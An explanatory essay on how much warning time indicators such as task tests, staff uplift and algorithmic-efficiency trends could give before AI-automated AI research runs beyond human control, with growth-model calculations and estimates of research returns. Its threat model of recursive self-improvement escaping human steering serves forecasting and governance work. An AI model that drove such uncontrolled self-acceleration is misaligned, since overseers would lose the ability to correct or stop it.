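# How much warning time leading indicators could give before runaway AI progress

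## What counts as warning time

Warning time is the interval between the first signs that AI systems are speeding up their own development and the point when that development becomes too fast for people to control. Its length matters to governments and AI companies because most of their possible responses, such as tighter security, a slower training programme or a new law, take weeks at best and often years. The length is uncertain partly because nobody knows how strongly AI systems will speed up AI research. A surprising amount of the uncertainty comes from people choosing different start and end points for the interval.

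AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. It includes devising training methods, writing code, preparing data, running experiments on large stocks of specialised chips and discussing the results. AI systems now do a good part of this work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, collect figures that AI companies publish about themselves. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the part of its R&D work that AI systems carried out while people supervised only at a high level grew from 1% to 26%. The paper has more than twenty authors, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic. They think people should take seriously the possibility that AI R&D will be fully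 automated within the next few years, meaning that AI systems could do every task in the field without human labour.

### How AI research could feed on itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes his passage and builds on it.

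Good's argument depends on a machine that has already surpassed its makers, but in the present-day argument, a system that takes over only part of the research can already make the next system arrive sooner. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. As AI systems get better and faster at AI R&D, they in effect enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it further.

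The enlargement could be very big. The paper estimates that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives the work of twenty million researchers, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. The paper's margin of error is a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much computing power to run as today's do. Twenty million researchers also wouldn't get twenty million times as much done as one, because they would duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips.

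The loop's speed depends on its generation time, which is the time between an AI system and the improved successor it helps to build. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, though adjusting an existing one takes much less. Each generation takes many months if AI also has to design better chips, and years if it has to build more chip factories. A sudden acceleration is therefore most plausible in software, where the warning could also be shortest.

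None of this guarantees an explosion. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs take time no matter how capable the researchers are. Much of the theory depends on the returns to research, or r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. After full automation, and without other bottlenecks, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In a software-only takeoff, better algorithms, data and code carry progress to the runaway stage on roughly the existing stock of chips. An acceleration is compute-bound when its speed depends on how fast computing power for experiments and training can grow.

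*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, describes the field as divided over the risks and timelines of an intelligence explosion and over whether one is possible. It uses a looser definition of the term, in which AI builds more advanced AI, each round is faster and better than the last, and capabilities grow exponentially. That is a fair description of a process, but it gives no clear point to measure warning time from. By the estimate that Chan and colleagues use, software improvements already double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, which is also exponential growth.

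Measuring warning time requires a measure of the pace of AI progress, defined here as the current rate divided by an earlier reference rate. A pace of 2 means that two years of progress at the earlier rate now happen in one year. Runaway progress is AI-driven acceleration too fast for people to steer. There is no agreed threshold for it, but a pace of 10 is convenient for worked examples. At that pace, a year of progress at the earlier rate takes about five weeks.

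### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is a measurement that moves before the event people want to anticipate, as building permits move before new houses appear. For self-accelerating AI research the main ones are these:

- Task tests: how long or difficult a piece of research work an AI system can complete on its own.
- Staff uplift: how much more a person or team produces with AI help.
- Share of research done by AI: the fraction of code, experiments or whole projects that AI systems carry out.
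- Pace on a capability index: how fast a score combined from many benchmarks rises, compared with an earlier period.
- Algorithmic efficiency: how fast the computing power needed for a given result falls.

Scores on task tests can rise early, because a system has to be able to do a piece of research before it can speed research up. They can also rise too early, so a high score doesn't show how far off the acceleration is. RE-Bench, for instance, gives AI systems and human experts the same self-contained research problems and compares how far each gets in a given number of hours. Charles Foster of METR, the nonprofit that built the test, told Transformer in *When AI starts writing itself* that it works as an early warning because real AI R&D demands so much more than the test does.

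Uplift is the indicator that people most often mistake for the pace of AI progress. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in this investigation, staff with access to the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before. METR took the 1.9 figure from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The AECI also covers Anthropic's unreleased models.

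Some of the gap may come from staff overrating themselves, and some comes from arithmetic. If AI makes half of a project instantaneous and the other half takes as long as before, the project finishes only twice as fast, however large a speedup people report for the first half. Counts of output can also exaggerate progress. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

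Algorithmic efficiency is the indicator closest to the feedback loop, and it is hard to interpret. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a post from a futurism writing programme, names shortening efficiency doubling times at the major developers as the most immediate sign that research compounds. But those developers keep buying chips for experiments, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether doubling times shortened because of more AI labour or more computing power.

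### Where the clock starts

A warning period can start either when the pace of AI progress first changes or when data can first show the change. Suppose AI help raises the pace at a company from 1 to 1.5. The change won't show immediately in a capability index, which gains a data point only when somebody finishes and tests a new model. The data points also scatter, so several models have to score above the old trend before anyone can say that it has bent.

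How early a change can be detected also depends on who has the data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who sees only Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He writes that this explanation no longer works once the unreleased models are included. Anthropic's staff had those models' scores before anyone outside the company did.

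Even parties who share the data can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI R&D and said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR saw a private version of that report and much other internal data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

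The cleanest convention is to start the warning window at the first sign of self-accelerating research that an observer with complete and immediate data could detect, and to end it at runaway progress. The window then starts when the pace of research changes, and the time real observers need before their data show the change counts separately as a delay.

### Where the clock stops

The warning window could end when AI progress reaches a chosen pace. People can measure the pace at least roughly, but the threshold is arbitrary. METR's best estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was plausible. The window may therefore be over already if the threshold is 2 times, but with a threshold of 10 times it is still open and might never close. Transformer cites interview-based research in which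 automation multiplies the pace by between 2 and 20, and at the low end progress would never become 10 times as fast.

Full automation of AI R&D is a more natural end point for warning time, since from then on human labour no longer limits the loop, but it can still be too late or too early. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. If that happens, measuring up to full automation overstates the warning time. If r is below 1, full automation could speed up progress only temporarily, and people might keep their ability to steer it.

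People fear the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. It is also the hardest endpoint for warning time to put a date on, because no instrument registers it and it probably differs from one decision-maker to another. A company can halt its own training run long after a legislature has run out of time to pass a law. The point could also come very early. Chan and colleagues warn that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins, which on the most pessimistic reading leaves no time between the start of the explosion and the point of no return.

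Many apparent conflicts between published estimates disappear once it is clear when each period starts and ends. The calculation in Chan and colleagues gives about a year and a half from full automation to a tenfold pace of progress. Mowshowitz, writing in November 2026, says that a naive extrapolation puts "full RSI" less than a year away. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and in its full form an AI system develops its own successor without human help. His period ends roughly where the other begins, so the two estimates are compatible and together come to less than two and a half years. That sum is probably too high, because the year and a half starts from today's rate of progress, and the pace could be well above today's by the time full automation arrives.

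Other estimates measure the time until AI reaches a given level of ability, regardless of how fast it is progressing. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* addresses how long the world has between near-human and superintelligent AI, and how much warning the public gets before superintelligence. If AI progresses at 10 times its former pace for one month, it adds only ten months of progress at the former pace, which may or may not be enough to reach superintelligence. So a forecast that AI will soon reach that pace is compatible with a forecast that superintelligence is a long way off.

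### What the delays leave over

A window is of use only to the extent that somebody can act inside it. Three delays eat into it. The detection delay runs from the change in the pace to the moment the available data can show it. The reporting delay runs from the measurement to its reaching those who could act on it. The response delay runs from their receiving the warning to an action that takes effect. What remains is the usable window:

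usable window = time from the change in pace to runaway progress − detection delay − reporting delay − response delay

Suppose, using invented numbers that are not estimates, that the pace of progress at a developer starts to rise on 1 January and progress becomes runaway 18 months later, on 1 July of the following year. The change becomes visible in the data after five months, on 1 June. The finding reaches a government three months later, on 1 September, and the government takes six months to put a measure into effect, on 1 March the next year. The usable window is 18 − 5 − 3 − 6 = 4 months, from March to July.

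If the 18 months shrink to 12 and the delays stay the same, the window is 12 − 14 = −2 months, so the measure takes effect two months after progress has run away. The window can be negative even when people see the change in advance. In this example, the data show the change seven months before progress runs away, and the government knows about it four months before.

The result of the subtraction depends on who is being warned. The developer's own staff do not wait for a report, so in the 18-month example their window is seven months even if they respond no faster than the government. Outsiders depend on what the company shares. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that outside observers and policymakers struggle to gauge the rate of progress because most research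 happens inside the labs. The reporting delay for some evidence has no foreseeable end. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

An estimate of warning time that starts on the day the data first showed an acceleration already excludes the detection delay. One that ends at the last moment when a response could still succeed already excludes the time needed to respond. Subtracting all three delays from either estimate would count a delay twice and make the result too pessimistic.

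The delays also need not run one after another, as they do in the example. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, so that part of the response happens before the warning. If the government in the example had drafted its measure beforehand and then needed two months instead of six, the 12-month case would end with two months to spare.

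## How much time a growth model leaves once progress speeds up

The worked example subtracted its delays from 18 months, an invented number. No one has observed runaway AI progress, so a less arbitrary number has to come from a model. Most writers use the same one, an equation from the economics of growth adapted to software. In that model, once fully automated research starts to accelerate, the growth rate approaches infinity at a definite date, and it has doubled by the halfway point to that date.

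### The equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe technology in general. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it like this:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is software efficiency, or how much a given stock of chips can do with the current algorithms. dA/dt is the amount by which it improves per unit of time.
- L is research labour, whether human or artificial.
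- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β describes how ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, each researcher adds the same percentage to A however good the software already is. If β is 1, each adds only the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

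The growth rate of software efficiency, g, is dA/dt divided by A. With a fixed number of human researchers and any β above 0, g falls as A rises, so progress slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing. Most industries are in this position. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that steady progress has required ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

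Full automation changes what L stands for. If AI systems do all the research, labour depends on how many of them the available chips can run, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many. So L = C · A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β), and therefore g = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

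If C is constant, as in a software-only takeoff (the effect of limits on computing power comes later), progress accelerates only when λ is larger than β. In that case, g rises with A, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. If λ and β are equal, growth stays exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth fades. This is the same test as before, since r, the returns to research, equals λ/β.

Ord's paper uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1+λ−β. Both versions of r cross 1 at the same point, and both are about 1.39 for the values that Chan and colleagues use (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), but they usually differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for example, r is 2 as defined here and 1.3 in Ord's notation.

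Cunningham and colleagues derive the same threshold from a more general framework. They measure feedback using elasticities, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one per cent. Better software can raise further progress in software directly or by making AI systems better researchers. They add up the strength of all such effects, and the acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. The total can also exceed 1 for a while and then drop back as some input runs short, which would produce a spurt of growth. They tentatively calculate that today's feedback is below the threshold but rising.

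### Why the remaining time is finite

When A rises by one per cent, g rises by (λ−β) per cent. And A is itself rising at the rate g, so g climbs at the rate (λ−β)·g². It is easier to follow the inverse, 1/g, because that falls by the same amount, λ−β, in every unit of time. Anything that falls steadily reaches zero on a date one can work out in advance:

T = 1 / (g(λ−β))

Here g is the growth rate at the start and T is the time from then until 1/g reaches zero. At that point the growth rate would be infinite, and the curve of A would have a vertical asymptote. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The usual view is that the equation describes part of A's growth well but fails at some point before the growth rate becomes infinite.

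The same steady fall gives the date for any pace along the way, counting the growth rate at the start as a pace of 1. Progress reaches pace m at

t = T(1 − 1/m)

So progress takes half of T to reach a pace of 2, three-quarters to reach 4 and nine-tenths to reach 10.

In a growth model, software efficiency can double infinitely many times before a fixed date if each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, because a series like 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... has a finite sum (2, in this case). Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient and the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. Each later doubling also takes 75% as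 long as the one before, so the whole infinite series takes eight months. If the second doubling takes six papers instead, it lasts three months, the next lasts four and a half, and progress slows. Doublings get faster if the work needed for each one grows by less than a factor of two each time, and slower if it grows by more.

A fizzle can be fast at first. Forethought also considers a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as capable in under a year. An observer would see progress that is much faster than today's but already slowing.

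The most useful feature of the accelerating case for estimating warning time is that when the pace has just doubled, the time left before the asymptote equals the time the doubling took. Going from pace m to pace 2m takes T/2m, and at pace 2m the time left is also T/2m. For example, if the pace has just doubled in ten months, ten months are left. This rule can be applied without knowing λ or β.

By contrast, r doesn't determine how long the process lasts. It shows whether progress accelerates, but T depends on the difference between λ and β. Halving both λ and β doubles T without changing r. The λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use is an average over three areas of AI research. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord's version of the equation doesn't allow a λ above 1. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same would make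 every interval in the following example 40% longer.

### The 18-month case

Chan and colleagues start from the estimate that software efficiency doubles in 4.5 months. With λ−β = 0.39, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the growth rate rises tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. They round this up to nine doublings, which take 17 months in total, and report the result as about a year and a half.

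If the pace reaches 10 at 18 months, and that is nine-tenths of T, then T is 20 months. The rest of the table's schedule is calculated from the formula and is not a forecast by Chan and colleagues.

| Pace | Month when progress reaches it | Months left before pace 10 | Software efficiency compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18 | 1 times |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 11.3 | 3 times |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 times |
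| 4 | 15 | 3 | 35 times |
| 10 | 18 | 0 | about 370 times |

More than half of the window passes before progress is twice as fast as at the start. In the last three months, software becomes about ten times as efficient. More progress can therefore happen during a detection delay than its length suggests. With the five-month delay from the earlier example, the doubling of the pace at month 10 would be detected at month 15. By then progress would be four times as fast as at the start, and the three months the finding took to reach a government would use up the remaining time.

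The choice of threshold for runaway progress hardly matters on this curve. Raising it from 5 to 20 moves the end of the window only from month 16 to month 19.

Small choices in the calculation matter about as much. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it would at today's rate, although in the continuous equation growth would already be speeding up during that time. Putting today's growth rate into the formula for T moves the asymptote to about month 17 and pace 10 to month 15. That three-month shift is as long as the stretch between pace 4 and pace 10 in the table.

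### Why a doubling measured today does not fit into the table

The table counts time from the day of full automation. So although METR's best estimate for Anthropic is a pace of about 2, the eight months listed for that pace are not an estimate of the time left now.

Before that day, L = C · A doesn't hold. People still do part of the work, so making the AI systems twice as efficient does not double the research labour. A company's pace can double because AI has taken over a batch of coding tasks, or because the company bought more chips, and then stay at 2 for years. So although a pace of 2 in the model is evidence that a feedback loop is speeding up progress on a known schedule, at a real company it may only reflect a single improvement.

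A single large improvement could be dangerous enough on its own. Ord points out that if AI help made everything happen ten times as fast, the curve would keep its shape, but the world would get a decade of progress every year. That would count as runaway progress by the threshold used here, and if the change came all at once, there would be no gradual acceleration beforehand to serve as a warning.

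Chan and colleagues let fully automated research begin at today's rate of progress, but AI systems good enough to do all of the research would probably have sped it up already. Forethought guesses that the first fully automated systems might cut the doubling time of software efficiency to a month or two. T is inversely proportional to the starting growth rate, so a faster start shortens it. With λ−β still at 0.39, progress would reach ten times today's pace a little over two months after full automation if the first doubling took one month, or about six and a half months after if it took two.

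The whole warning window could still be 18 months or longer. If the pace is already 4 or 5 when full automation arrives, it rose from 1 to that level earlier, while people and AI systems shared the work, and those months are part of the window too. We can't calculate how many there were from the equation with L = C · A. An observer who starts counting only at full automation would miss most of them.

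Even after full automation, observers would need to measure the right quantity. Pace in the model means the growth rate of software efficiency, but outsiders mostly see points on a capability index. The two paces agree only if the index gains the same number of points each time efficiency doubles. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale can therefore affect whether AI progress looks faster than exponential. It has much less effect on whether progress is heading for an asymptote, as long as both measures can grow without limit.

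### Faster than exponential, with no asymptote

The formula for T assumes that dA/dt is proportional to a fixed power of A. Economists like this form because changing one number, the exponent, lets it describe slow, exponential or explosive growth. Ord's first objection is that it leaves out growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite in finite time. In the standard equation, all faster-than-exponential growth has a vertical asymptote, so people who see the growth rate rise may wrongly infer that there must be a finite deadline.

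To see why, let dA/dt be any function f(A). The time needed for a small gain in A is that gain divided by f(A), so the time to climb from the starting level to infinity is the sum (strictly, the integral) of all those small times. If the sum is finite, there is an asymptote. For A raised to any power above 1 it is finite. For

dA/dt = A · log A

it is infinite, although growth is still faster than any exponential. A then grows as an exponential of an exponential. Ord offers a way in which this could come about. Suppose that A is the number of AI researchers, and that each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number because they learn a little from each other's work. He admits that the range of functions between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow, and that a modest tendency of ideas to get harder to find would push progress out of it.

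Ord doesn't work out in his paper how this would affect warning time, but the calculation is short. When dA/dt is proportional to A · log A, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the pace doubles at regular intervals. Under the standard equation, each doubling of the pace takes half as long as the one before. He also mentions a gentler pattern, with growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. That is also faster than exponential and has no asymptote. The next table sets all these curves to reach pace 2 at month 10.

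| Shape of growth | Pace at month 5 | Pace at month 10 | Month when progress reaches pace 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equation, asymptote at month 20 | 1.33 | 2 | 18 |
| dA/dt proportional to A · log A | 1.41 | 2 | 33 |
| Pace rises by the same amount each month | 1.5 | 2 | 90 |

At month 10, someone who has measured the pace perfectly but doesn't know the shape of the curve could have 8, 23 or 80 months left. The only earlier sign is the pace at month 5, which would have been 1.33, 1.41 or 1.5 respectively. Measurements as uncertain as METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, would not distinguish these curves until well after month 10.

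Ord draws a similar conclusion. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on f(A) over its whole range, and strong returns at one level of A can make up for weak returns at another. Measurements over a limited period therefore can't prove that an explosion is under way, or rule one out, without assuming a particular shape for f(A). Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as evidence for an explosion, and suggests also looking at how the elasticity has been changing. That seems right, but it means the eight months in the first table depend as much on the standard equation as on any data. They are better read as a cautious planning assumption than as a central estimate.

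### How long one generation takes

Ord's second objection is that the equation describes a smooth process in which every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next, but real AI development goes in rounds, each of which takes one generation time.

If the generation time is fixed, growth has no asymptote, however large the gain in each round, because only a finite number of rounds fit between any two dates and each adds a finite amount. For example, growth at a rate equal to the square of the current level produces an asymptote in the smooth equation, but adding that square once per round produces only double-exponential growth. There is also no asymptote if generation times shrink but never fall below some positive minimum.

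An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to approach zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. Rounds lasting 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2, but the sum of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit, so rounds of those lengths produce no asymptote. If the total time is finite, the gain per round hardly matters, and adding the same small amount every time is enough. Ord uses an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers that they improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, the one after it takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite.

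On this view, a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already very short, such as when an AI system rewrites the software tools around itself within seconds, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the long first phase of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. Ord told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

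A floor on generation time makes even a high but finite pace, such as pace 10, harder to reach. Progress could still reach pace 10 with a constant generation time, but each generation would have to improve greatly on the last. At ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. If each generation took three months, it would have to be about 100 times as efficient as its predecessor, compared with about 1.6 times at today's pace. If each took one month, it would have to be about five times as efficient.

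Ord sketches how progress with such a floor would look from outside, assuming each round improves the system by a constant factor. At first, human research drives ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. When generation times can fall no further, progress settles into a new, much faster exponential and stops accelerating. Eventually it reaches some limit on what software can do. The effect on the warning window depends on where the pace levels off. If it levels off at 4, runaway progress never arrives by the definition used here, but if it levels off at 30, the floor makes little difference before pace 10.

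### What a three-month training run would do to the window

The three-month training run is the most obvious candidate for a lower limit on the time left, but Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much long runs would slow progress.

In the 18-month example, a developer that finishes one model every three months completes six after the start. Suppose, generously, that software keeps following the smooth curve between models and that an observer gets each model's score at once. Comparing each model with the one before gives average paces of 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.1, 3.1 and 6.1. The first reading above 2 comes at month 12, when the actual pace is already 2.5. Six months remain, with only one more model due before the final one at month 18. An observer who waits for two consecutive readings above 2 before raising the alarm gets the second at month 15, with three months left.

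If improvements reach the AI researchers only through a new training run, progress would be slower and the observer would have more time. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how much slower. It argues that training runs could become shorter than three months. A developer whose training methods have become twice as efficient can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time if the work can be spread over enough chips. If software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles without retraining, it has to double six times with retraining, because the developer uses one of the doublings to shorten training runs. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer.

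By the same reasoning, retraining would lengthen the schedule by about 40% in the 18-month example, where the pace doubles after only about 2.6 doublings of software efficiency. Progress would reach pace 2 at month 14 and pace 10 at month 25, leaving 11 months between them instead of 8. Retraining slows progress more when the acceleration would otherwise have been faster.

The effect is much larger if developers have not shortened their training runs beforehand. Forethought's spreadsheet model starts with a run of 100 days and software that already doubles every month. Under one typical set of assumptions, the time to the asymptote is 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. With a starting run of 30 days, the times are 5 and 10 months. The model begins roughly where the warning window as defined here would have ended, because a doubling every month is, by the note's estimate, about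 ten times as fast as progress was when the note was published. The figures are therefore not warning times, but the comparison between them still applies. Long runs can double or triple the duration if automation comes suddenly, and they matter much less if it comes gradually and runs shrink along the way.

There are good reasons to expect shorter training runs. Forethought observes that a longer run produces a better model, which is worth waiting for when progress is slow but less so when the model will be obsolete within weeks. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training or better tools, without starting again. Ord accepts that a developer could cut any of these times substantially and disputes only that the cuts could go on indefinitely. The disagreement is therefore about the minimum, which nobody has measured. A minimum of three months would probably keep the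 pace well below 10, whereas a minimum of a week might not constrain it until it was far above 10.

A floor on generation length also has a drawback for warning. If generations stay long while progress speeds up, each new model is a bigger jump, and Ord worries that society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Observers would have more time but fewer models to judge by, and the decisive jump could fall between two consecutive models.

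Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the long first phase of training and for later training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. These figures would be a useful leading indicator, since generation times can fall before any capability index shows faster progress. They would need careful interpretation, because a developer that cut its training runs from three months to one would give observers three times as many models to compare but would also loosen one of the main limits on its own pace.

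## Slow and ambiguous acceleration near the threshold

The 18-month example assumes that λ exceeds β by 0.39. Because T = 1/(g(λ−β)), the time grows without limit as this gap closes. If r is just above 1, the warning window can last for decades, but for the first several years nobody may be able to tell whether progress is accelerating, holding steady or fading.

Suppose software efficiency starts growing at g = 1 a year, or doubling about every eight months. After t years, its growth rate is 1/(1 − (λ−β)t). Chan and colleagues use estimates that put β close to 1, so a λ−β of 0.05 corresponds to an r of about 1.05.

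| λ−β | Pace after 1 year | Pace after 3 years | Time to reach pace 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.87 | never |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | never |
| +0.05 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 18 years |
| +0.4 | 1.67 | past the asymptote | 2¼ years |

A gap of 0.4 is easy to see after a year. But after three years, software efficiency is doubling every 7 months with a gap of +0.05 and every 9½ months with a gap of −0.05. Real measurements are much coarser than that difference. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. An error that affects all years equally would cancel out in a comparison between years. But the interval is for an average over eleven years, and finding a change requires splitting those years into shorter periods with less data in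 each.

A capability index has the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score, and they assume the same for a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. On those figures, three years of software progress add about 21 points if the gap is +0.05 and 18 points if it is −0.05. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and the difference between fourfold and fivefold growth amounts to more than four points over three years. A small error in estimating compute growth could therefore lead an observer to mistake fading software progress for acceleration. With a gap of +0.05, the pace would take more than four and a half years to reach even 1.3, the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic.

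### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a crude estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. They advise treating this figure with particular caution.

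They rely more on Epoch's analyses of particular fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (how much training data is needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

These figures leave out some kinds of progress. Better tools and further training after the main run multiply the gains from better algorithms, which could up to double r. Counting new capabilities as well as efficiency might double it again. Eth and Davidson therefore guess that r is currently between 1 and 4, and lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a future with a fixed stock of chips. With β at 1 and software growing at the rate in the table of paces, an r of 2 leads to pace 10 in 11 months, and an r of 0.5 cuts the pace by a third within a year.

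Chan and colleagues take their estimates from a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also for Epoch, which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. Even that interval leaves the warning time very uncertain. With β at 1 and the same starting growth rate, progress would reach pace 10 in about five months if the true value were 3.2, and in about thirteen years if it were 1.1.

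More careful statistics won't remove much of this uncertainty, because only a few fields have usable data, and for most of them the record of software progress is a single average growth rate. Ho and Whitfill have to assume that progress was steady, so their method couldn't detect a recent change in r.

Research effort is even harder to measure. Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in a field. The count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas researchers borrowed if the field is defined too narrowly, and includes people who contributed nothing if it is defined too broadly. These errors affect r unless the people wrongly left out or included grew in number at the same rate as the rest, and nobody knows whether they did.

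It's also unclear what to count as better software. The estimates use training efficiency, or how much computing power it takes to build a model of a given ability. But the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on how efficiently finished models run, and returns to research may differ between the two kinds of efficiency. Chan and colleagues add that the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make r lower than estimated. But if one brilliant AI researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, gains in ability would enlarge the research effort by more than the models assume.

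### If ideas run out along the way

An estimate of r that is correct now may later become wrong. There is presumably a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, and at that limit r would be 0 because further research could not improve the software. Forethought sees no good reason to think that the limit lies just above the first fully automated systems. Humans were merely the first species intelligent enough to do science, and developers will probably train those systems with far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood. By the same argument, the sooner full automation arrives, the less r will have fallen by then.

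A falling r can stop an acceleration that looks dangerous at first. Suppose λ−β begins at 0.4 and declines steadily to zero over two years. The pace after one year is 1.43, compared with 1.67 if the gap had stayed at 0.4. With ordinary measurement errors, an observer couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. After two years the pace is 1.67 and no longer rising, whereas with a constant gap it would be 5.

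Past progress is little help in predicting such a decline. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* points out that current rates reveal little about how hard it will be to find ideas nobody has looked for yet. The decline could come soon because, according to Cunningham and colleagues, AI systems working on their own may quickly use up the easy improvements to an algorithm.

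They also show how a bottleneck can turn an acceleration into a short spurt. If AI can improve only one of two training processes that use equal computing power, training as a whole can become at most twice as efficient. They think it very likely that AI will be better at some parts of model training than others, and likely that this will cause spurts. Governments that treated each spurt as the start of runaway progress could raise several false alarms.

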